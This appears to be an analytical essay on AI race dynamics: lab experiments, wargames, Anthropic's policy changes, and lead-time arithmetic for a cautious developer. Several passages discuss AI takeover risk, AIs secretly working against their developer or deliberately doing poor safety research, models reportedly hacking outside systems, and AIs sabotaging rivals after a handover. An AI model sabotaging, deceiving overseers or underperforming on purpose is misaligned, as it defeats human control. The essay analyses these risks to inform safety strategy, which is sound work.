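The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. The researchers fitted two full statistical models. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one model and about a quarter in the other. The first result was barely significant, and the second was not significant. After a round in which only one player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and that player was more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were. Players fall behind in this game only if their rival has chosen Unsafe more often, so fear of losing is hard to separate from retaliation. The researchers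 looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they present them as exploratory.

The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but only weak evidence that falling behind itself makes them reckless. The first result is fairly encouraging for a restrained developer, since a rival that copies Unsafe moves may also copy Safe ones.

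Choices made for a bonus of a few pounds can't show how someone would behave with a company or a life at stake. The game also leaves out the most important danger, that an AI that escapes control could kill the people who lost the race too. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. And the players had no staff, investors or regulators to answer to, any of whom might push a real developer to take more risk or less.

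### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven language models and the human players played the first five rounds of the same game.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models were more extreme than the average person, in one direction or the other, and also less varied. When Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

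Part of the difference may come from the opponents. The models played against copies of themselves, so a cautious model always faced a cautious rival, while people played against strangers. If players tend to copy each other, this alone would push the models towards the extremes.

The models may not have understood the race well either. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff of a choice 17% of the time. Instructions also had a large effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, as the "falling behind" account predicts. When the researchers described its company's executive as having a large appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose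 Unsafe in 63% of rounds when leading or tied and 50% when last.

These results are a poor guide to how people will run AI companies. They matter more if companies ask models whether to slow down. The advice could then depend heavily on the model and the wording of the question.

### Forty-three wargames

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams act as the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies working towards AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

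In almost all of these games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy such an AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew about AI safety and had argued for it during the game. Teams playing companies spent much time telling governments how important safety was, but then put most of their researchers on capability and left safety until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it.

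Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. When a treaty was in place, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was not. Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem of hidden progress in their model.

In the games, several teams often reached the final technology in the same turn, so an early lead did not guarantee finishing alone. In quite a few, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the technology. A restrained developer would have to worry about both simultaneous finishes and attacks.

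No team waited in any of the 43 games, which is striking even though the games are weaker evidence than 43 independent tests would be. The evidence is mostly the memories of the three people who ran the games, who filled in a standard form for only 17 of them. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, partly to make players aware of the danger. Players knew the game would end in a few hours, so they had little reason to give up a win for the sake of what came afterwards.

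### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised that, regardless of what other companies did, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

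Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out Anthropic's own safety roadmap and risk reports. An appendix lists commitments related to competitors.

In practice, the change meant that Anthropic would no longer have to fall behind its rivals if it failed to finish safeguards on time. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on its own judgment that a model's benefits exceeded its risks. Mowshowitz still thought it more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later.

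A company's promise to pause even if its rivals don't is most useful if it survives competition, because that is when pausing means losing ground. Anthropic's promise lasted less than two and a half years. The company still slowed down nine months after the promise ended, but rivals can no longer rely on a published rule to predict whether it will hold back.

### Holding models back from customers

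Developers have been more willing to restrict who may use a finished model. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, only to selected defenders. In November 2026 the company went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. The pause delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

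A developer that restricts a model's release loses sales and perhaps a place at the top of public rankings. The restriction does much less damage to its technical lead, because its own researchers can still use the model. It may even protect that lead by making distillation harder. Restricting release mostly reduces the risk of misuse by outsiders, and does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it.

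On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) also mentions the removal of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic didn't choose to withdraw the models, so the case isn't evidence of restraint, but it gives some idea of how a short interruption affects a leading company. After the 19-day withdrawal, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 within about two months, and in November Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's index.

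A company can evidently keep its place after nearly three weeks off the market. But the order only took away products and let development of the next model continue, so three weeks without training or research might be harder to survive.

### A six-week delay in training

Anthropic came closer to real restraint. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment. No security incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

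Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scores on Epoch AI's index usually rise 14 points a year, so six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, or 3.2 if progress is twice as fast. Even a gap that small could easily put Anthropic behind if the delay also pushes back the finished model and OpenAI doesn't slow down as well, since OpenAI had matched Anthropic's best public model within about a week that same month.

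Delaying a new model may not set a company back by the full length of the delay, because it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime and better preparation may save time later. But Anthropic also moved staff away from capabilities work. Constantin reports that dozens of technical staff had gone from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and that more than 100 others were now following, including several of its most senior capability leads. This is probably a real sacrifice, since those people can't also work on the next model's capabilities.

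The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a large advance in its Gemini models. So at least one rival was already progressing faster through self-improvement, which Amodei wanted everyone to slow down.

Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in the technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A single morning's price is weak evidence, but it goes against the idea that investors will immediately punish any company that slows down. Shareholders may have thought the delay was too short to hurt, or that it made regulation of Anthropic's rivals more likely.

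### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

Amodei wants most of the slowing down to be collective. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, argued that capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. It proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI.
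3. The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety, while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk of xAI, backed the call.

Many of their employees had asked for something similar in July. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 people working at AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They also appealed to a government, although their employers could have slowed down without one.

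*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the training delay, turned the September plan into principles for a federal law. The differences between what Anthropic does alone and what Amodei wants for everyone are easiest to see side by side.

| Measure | Anthropic alone | Proposed for all leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Publishes risk reports | Assess risks whenever training or internal use of a new frontier model begins |
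| Outside evaluators inside the company | Yes | Required by law |
| Wait before a new model helps to build better ones | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Pace of development | One delay of at least six weeks | Rules to pace the frontier |
| General pause | No longer promised | Opposed |

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will keep that model out of capability research for 14 days. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. If it took six more generations of models to go from the start of self-improvement to extreme capability, as Häggström supposes, the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to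 18 months. In both cases, older models could continue the research during the waits.

A company might be willing to wait 14 days before using its new models even if its rivals don't wait, but not 90 days. In the TasteVal experiments, the efficiency with which the best models chose experiments doubled about every three months. If that progress is smooth, then by a rough calculation, a rival that uses its new models immediately has an AI researcher about 11% more efficient than that of an equal company that waits 14 days. The rival's advantage is nearly 60% if the company waits 60 days and almost 100% if it waits 90, but nobody gains this advantage if everyone waits.

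Amodei doesn't want to stop, with or without others, and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that building it safely is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a sort of promise to pause alone, but the company would decide when it applied.

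### An accord with no speed limit

The companies did agree on something together that autumn. On September 29, 2026, executives of Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

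1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

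None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop models, so a company could satisfy them all and still train its next model as soon as it had the chips. Better checks might slow a company down if they found a serious problem, but each signatory would decide for itself how to respond. In Gan's model, audits don't change the reward for speed, which also suggests that the layers would have little effect on the race.

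The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the teams in Intelligence Rising that praised safety in public and neglected it in private were fairly realistic.

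### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when companies shape rules for their own benefit, for example so that smaller competitors can't afford to comply. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic's warnings about AI and calls for regulation sometimes drew this accusation.

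Anthropic would have something to gain from AI regulation. It already has evaluators in its offices and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring both would cost its rivals more. Outside audits are also a heavier burden for a small company than for one worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to keep the current leaders ahead.

But several details fit the charge badly. The wait would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would fall on the leaders first and give followers time to catch up. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company trying to protect itself would normally want one weak federal law to replace stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because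 they followed the rules.

The plan looks more like an attempt to escape a bad race than to shut out competitors, although it could do some of both. Whatever the motive, a restrained developer would benefit from any rule that slowed rivals building general systems, as long as the rule didn't burden limited systems just as heavily.

Mowshowitz's own criticism is more serious for anyone hoping to learn from Anthropic, because he concludes that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to influence how others race, and that its example encourages them to do the same. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always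 become more interested in it. The strategy works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### Slower, but no less general

The companies' decisions resemble the experiment with paired players more than the wargames. Anthropic gave up a promise that held whatever its competitors did, and it reserves its longest proposed wait for a law that would bind them too. A player who chooses Safe as long as the rival does would behave in much the same way. Unlike every team in the wargames, Anthropic delayed while it was level with its closest rival and under no immediate threat. But the wargame teams made their choice at the very end of the race, when they were close to winning. Waiting six weeks before training one more model is a smaller sacrifice, and nobody yet knows whether a company would wait if it thought the next system would decide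 the race.

The decisions described here changed when a company would train or release a general model, who could use it, and how many people worked on making it safe. None of them gave up general capability for safety. The model that Anthropic has put off until January is still its next-generation general model. Anthropic's misuse classifiers block certain requests, but the model keeps the ability to answer them. A restrained developer would instead have to announce, for example, a system that will be excellent at one protective task and deliberately poor at much of what customers would pay for.

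Anthropic wasn't trying to be such a developer either. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top is a plan to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. Anthropic's conduct therefore can't show whether a restrained developer would give up its restraint or lose its lead. It does show that the company most publicly committed to slowing down is, so far, willing to delay by about six weeks on its own.

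## How much lead a restrained developer would need

Anthropic's six-week delay is shorter than almost every lead that researchers have suggested for a careful developer. Their figures range from one month to ten years, partly because some are estimates of how long it takes to make a powerful system safe enough to use, while others are assumptions about how much time a developer will have, with advice on how to use it. Nobody has measured the time needed, and nobody has estimated it for a system built for a single task.

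### MIRI's estimates

MIRI's 2017 chain of steps required a large lead but didn't specify its length. That November, Yudkowsky gave numbers in a document published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote that a good project would need a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors. He called two years adequate, provided competitors could not obviously catch up by trying harder. He also described a single worldwide project that might spend ten or more extra years on alignment, but listed this as unrealistic.

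The one-year minimum comes from a scenario in which the developer has an AGI but can't yet align it well enough for even a minimal protective act. Yudkowsky expects this stage to last at least a year. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and destroy the world. Because the scenario assumes the least demanding task that would work, this estimate comes closer than any other to measuring the lead that the developer of a limited system would need. But it also assumes that the system is already dangerous when the year begins, so the developer gets no head start from choosing a limited task.

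Yudkowsky expects that after the protective act, the operators of the first limited AGI would have to keep monitoring every other AGI project, because their system would be far weaker than a superintelligence and could not defend against one. The developer needs its lead only until that monitoring begins, but it needs the staff and the authority for much longer.

By September 2021 Yudkowsky was gloomier. In a chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he predicted that somebody else would build AGI three months to two years after the first group. He expected that aligning a system powerful enough to stop them would take longer than that. He thought even a two-year lead would help only if alignment proved easier than he expected, and the work would still take some minimum time.

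MIRI's longest estimate was a delay of several years for designs not chosen with alignment in mind, which would include those of 2026. All of these estimates are judgments by a few people who think alignment is very hard, so their reasons are more useful than the numbers.

### Discoveries that force a redesign

In July 2017, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, listed some of the reasons an AI team might have to use up its lead. The list was later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. According to an introductory note, the group should have a lead of more than a year, built partly on ideas it hasn't published.

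Soares imagines a company, DeepAI, that has pushed towards AGI as fast as it reasonably could. Its system isn't dangerous yet, but if the company were reckless, it could have the system improving itself within a year. Soares then lists 17 kinds of discovery, three of them about limits, that could make the company stop and redesign, recode or retrain large parts of the system.

The company may want to stop the system from thinking about some subject, but find that the system wasn't designed to allow this. A simple block fails because the system moves to the nearest strategy that the block doesn't cover. A more thorough block may cripple the system. In one example, the company forbids thoughts about deceiving people, and the system can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. In another, a block on geopolitics stops the system from thinking at all, because one part had been managing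 an internal resource by having another part consider hypothetical questions about geopolitics. To fix this properly, the company has to change the architecture and do a lot of retraining.

The company may also want to remove every process that optimizes something without limit, such as one that makes memory use as efficient as possible. Soares calls this kind of optimization "argmaxing". A minimal system should stop when a result is good enough, because an unlimited search for the best way to reach even a dull goal may find a dangerous one. But the programmers may struggle to locate these processes, and limiting one may break a distant part of the system for reasons that nobody can work out.

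Finally, the company may learn late that it chose the wrong protective act. Suppose the act turns out to need deep modelling of human psychology, and the programmers decide that this is unsafe or that they can't get it ready in time. They would have to choose another act and do more redesign and retraining. This could delay a restrained developer especially, because the more closely it has fitted its system to the first task, the less of the system will suit the second.

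Filtering a subject out of the training text takes few resources, but that is only somewhat encouraging because Soares's company is trying to stop a finished system from reasoning in certain ways. Soares also says that adding a feature to Twitter is far harder than adding it to a bare copy written in an afternoon. By the same logic, a limit that is easy to build into a small research model might take months to build into a frontier system.

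Soares doesn't add up the delays. Some items would take "many months of effort", but one redesign might fix several, and Soares admits that each detailed story is unlikely. Soares later called the list narrow and said the real difficulty would come sooner, when the developers saw signs that their system was trying to kill everyone but didn't know how to change it. The list makes it plausible that limits could cause long delays, but it doesn't help estimate whether those delays would total three months or three years.

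A 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a faster approach for developers who can't count on having years. They audit the system several times during training, using many methods. If they find signs of misalignment, they quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again. If each attempt took three weeks and the fifth succeeded, the safety delay would be under four months. This works only for faults that rewinding can remove. Soares's discoveries mostly lie deeper, in how the whole system works, and the plan calls for changing course if developers keep failing in the same way.

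### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from how much time politics might allow. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes four plans and a fifth case, Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort to reduce that risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
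| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then quickly hand over to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Get safety research out of AIs with limited compute, and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
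| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E, but still thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

Yudkowsky treats the required lead as a threshold, below which everybody dies. In Greenblatt's scheme, risk falls as time and effort increase, but some remains even after ten years. The lead a developer needs therefore depends on how much risk it will accept. These percentages don't directly show the value of an extra month, because the plans differ in more than time. A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more careful companies and better security.

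### The AI 2040 roadmap

Greenblatt later worked out Plan C in more detail with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Their alignment roadmap is a supplement to *AI 2040*, a long scenario about how governments could delay superintelligence, but it assumes much less time than the scenario does. A responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and will accept a costly slowdown. The company goes through four phases:

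1. It prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive.
2. It guards against AIs that secretly work against it, while getting as much safety research out of them as it can.
3. It stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead on safety. By default, it stops when its AIs could take over both AI research and safety research if they were trustworthy.
4. It hands the work over to AIs, which then build their successors and decide the strategy.

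Greenblatt and Larsen recommend stopping late because more capable AIs can do more safety research in each month of the pause. They expect safety work to speed up less than the rest of AI research because it is harder to check. In one estimate, the speedup in safety research is the speedup in AI research raised to the power of 0.6. Safety research would then go about twice as fast when AI research goes three times as fast, and about five times as fast when AI research goes fifteen times as fast. A company that kept raising capability would therefore fall further behind on safety, even with AIs' help.

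The company keeps part of its lead in reserve during the pause so that its AIs have time to proceed carefully after the handover. The AIs will still have competitors, and they could give them a cheap alignment method, outrun them, get governments to regulate them, or sabotage them. Sabotage would be a pivotal act. The roadmap, which is a rough draft, assumes that such a company has a lead of at most twelve months, and it doesn't claim that this would be enough. It describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan.

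### What carries over to a limited system

A restrained developer would have to do most of the safety work that a general system requires, though it would have fewer capabilities to align. It would also need extra time to install the limits, and Soares's three discoveries show how that time could grow.

The handover is the part of Plan C that applies least to a restrained developer. Under Plan C, the company needs AIs it can trust to run everything, including research too difficult for people to check. A restrained developer needs a system that does one job under supervision, which is a lower standard. But it then has no AI to deal with its rivals, so it has to stop them itself.

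A restrained developer might also begin its safety work earlier. The company in the roadmap waits for AIs that can automate AI research, which are highly general. If the protective task doesn't require AIs that capable, the restrained developer can stop raising capability sooner, though it will then have weaker AIs to help with safety.

### The condition for acting first

Suppose that a general rival will have a dangerous system on a certain date. A developer with a lead of *L* months could have one *L* months before that date. If its protective task needs less capability, the developer can stop *G* months earlier still and begin the rest of its work. That work takes *S* months for safety, *T* months for the limits and *E* months to carry out the act. The developer acts first if:

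*L + G > S + T + E*

In other words, *L* has to exceed the required lead, *S* + *T* + *E* − *G*.

Suppose *L* = 3, *G* = 2, *S* = 12, *T* = 3 and *E* = 3, all in months. The value of *L* is about the lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in December 2026, and is a generous estimate of a lead over the other top companies. The value of *S* is Yudkowsky's minimum for safety. The other three values are invented. The developer has *L* + *G* = 5 months and needs *S* + *T* + *E* = 18, so it is 13 months short. It would need a lead of more than 16 months instead of 3.

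Plan C would provide a lead of at most nine months, which is less than Yudkowsky's minimum. Plan B would provide 12 to 36 months, which is enough over most of that range, and Plan A would provide far more than enough. So if Yudkowsky's minimum is right, a company can't succeed with the kind of lead it can win on its own.

The result depends mostly on *S* and *G*. This table shows how many months short the developer is when the other numbers stay the same.

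| Safety delay (*S*) | *G* = 0 | *G* = 2 | *G* = 6 | *G* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 to spare |
| 6 months | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 to spare |
| 12 months | 15 | 13 | 9 | 3 |
| 24 months | 27 | 25 | 21 | 15 |

The developer succeeds in only two of the sixteen cases. In both, the safety delay is six months or less and the task needs a year less progress than a dangerous system does. With a safety delay of 12 months, *G* would have to exceed 15 months. At the usual pace of 14 points a year on the ECI, that is a gap of about 17.5 points between a system that can stop every rival and one that is dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks there is no gap. A gap that large is more believable if the protective act depends on one narrow technical problem, but no act proposed so far clearly does.

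A developer also can't know *S* in advance, because it makes Soares's kind of discovery only after it has started. Suppose *S* is equally likely to be 3 months or 24. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer needs a lead of just over 7 months in the first case and 28 in the second. Planning for the average lead, 17.5 months, is a poor policy because the developer would still be late half the time, and everyone might die if it is late.

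### When rivals move twice as fast

If rivals progress twice as fast, *L* and *G* both halve. The other side of the condition shrinks only to the extent that the developer's own work speeds up.

| What speeds up | *L* + *G* | *S* + *T* + *E* | Months short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Only rivals | 2.5 | 18 | 15.5 |
| Rivals and safety work | 2.5 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Everything | 2.5 | 9 | 6.5 |

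If all work went twice as fast, the restrained developer's shortfall would be half as many months, but the developer would be no closer to winning because rivals would make twice as much progress each month. Only a change in relative speeds can reverse the result. If safety work speeds up less than AI research, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect, faster progress puts the restrained developer further behind.

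### Getting a longer lead in secret

The most direct remedy is a longer lead. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky argues that companies would have to stop publishing long before AGI is in sight. If a company waits until the last months, almost everything its rivals need will already be public, and the next group will need only about three more months to catch up.

Secrecy inside the company matters as well. If 150 employees and every system administrator know the important ideas, Yudkowsky expects some of them to talk casually outside work, and less trustworthy people to copy the files once a crisis begins. Yudkowsky wanted small groups whose work stayed hidden even from most colleagues. Yudkowsky also wanted companies to promote researchers who published nothing, because otherwise researchers who keep a discovery secret give up money and status.

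This remedy depends entirely on winning the race. In the example, the developer has to find 13 more months of lead and then protect the whole lead until it acts. During those 18 months of work, it would have a system, or at least ideas, that others would badly want to steal. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy*, Yudkowsky guesses that if the key ideas leaked, somebody could use a tenth of the labour to build an AGI that nobody can align, and finish sooner. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had the best chance of an adequate lead. In November 2026 the two leading companies' public models were about a week apart, so a secret lead of 16 months seems very unlikely unless one of them is hiding something extraordinary.

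### Choosing a design that is easier to align

A developer can also reduce *S* and *T* by choosing, early on, a design that people can understand and limit. Much of the safety work then happens before the system is powerful, when the deadline is further away. But such a design may be slower to improve, which would shorten the lead.

Suppose the better design cuts *S* from 12 months to 4 and *T* from 3 to 1, but sets the developer back five months, from three months ahead to two months behind. Now *L* + *G* is 0 and the remaining work takes 8 months, so the shortfall drops from 13 months to 8, and the developer's chances improve even though it has fallen behind. In general, an alignable design is worth choosing if it saves more months afterwards than it adds beforehand.

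Nobody has shown that a design like this can reach the frontier. If it can't, the developer never reaches the point where the savings begin. This remedy also depends on the developer winning, although rivals might adopt a good enough design, which would make their own systems less dangerous.

### Using AI for safety research

The roadmap relies mostly on AI help. If AI made safety research three times as fast, *S* would fall from 12 months to 4, and the shortfall from 13 months to 5.

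But an AI that can do years of difficult research is far from minimal, and may have to be nearly as capable as the systems the developer fears. If the developer waits for one, it loses the two months it hoped to save by aiming for a minimal system, and its lead is 7 months too short. If the same kind of AI also doubles its rivals' pace, the lead shrinks to a month and a half and the shortfall grows to 8.5 months. The developer would also have to guard against the AI deliberately doing poor safety research.

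Some combinations of lead and research speed would succeed. With a nine-month lead, the most that Plan C allows, and safety research three times as fast, the developer would have 11 months and need 10. It would act first by one month, provided its rivals didn't speed up as well. Even if it lost, sharing its safety research would help, as long as the winner used it.

### An agreement that slows everyone

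AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends using a treaty to gain the time. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems.

Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips. The inspection technology would take one or two years to get ready. Companies continue to train and sell AI, but under a capability limit that both countries raise together. The countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s,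 at about the level of the best human experts, and set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. People hand over some control around 2040 if they are confident by then that the AIs are aligned. Otherwise, the pause can continue.

The treaty adds its delay to the left side of the condition. In the example, any treaty that held rivals back for more than 13 months while safety work continued would be enough. A ten-year delay would cover every case in the table several times over. The inspectors also stop the rivals, so the developer no longer has to do that by itself.

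The parties do have to keep the treaty going. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach AI as good as the top experts, undetected, before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal itself would collapse or become much weaker by then. Alexander gives the risk of the deal failing as a reason not to go too slowly, noting that the American and Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

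A treaty that broke down after a few years would still have provided several times the 13 months in the example. But it could leave a restrained developer worse placed to finish any remaining work. The plan requires companies to make their research public, so nobody would have much of a lead, and every major country would have access to AIs that were close to the dangerous level. If the race then resumed, *L* would be close to zero and *G* would be small.

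Critics also doubt that limits on chips would hold AI back for long. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argues that researchers will probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Someone replies that most progress in algorithms has depended on large amounts of computation, and that Plan A is also meant to slow that progress. Another participant, who worked on the scenario's website, would rather restrict chips much more tightly and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo accepts that a complete shutdown might even be better than Plan A.

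The plan's authors are not confident it will work. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time. If three months is too short, the top row of the table doesn't apply, and that row contains one of the two cases where the restrained developer wins.

### Letting someone else win

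The roadmap mentions another option that needs no treaty. A responsible leading developer could stop raising capability, let its competitors pass, and put all its resources into safety. It would then give its methods to whichever company was about to hand over control to AIs. Giving up the lead would also show governments that it believed its own warnings.

*L* and *G* would still matter, because the work has to be ready before the winner's system becomes dangerous. But the developer would no longer need the *T* months for limits or the *E* months for a protective act. In the example, it would have 5 months for 12 months of safety work, a shortfall of 7 months instead of 13. If AI help cut the work to 4 months, the developer would finish in time, again provided its rivals didn't speed up.

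The methods help only if the winner uses them. Greenblatt and Larsen think competitors might fail to apply them properly, though they warn that a company in the lead has a selfish reason to believe this. They also doubt that any chief executive would agree to be overtaken. The winner would be most likely to adopt a well-tested method that is quick to apply, because a company racing to finish first is unlikely to accept a delay of months.
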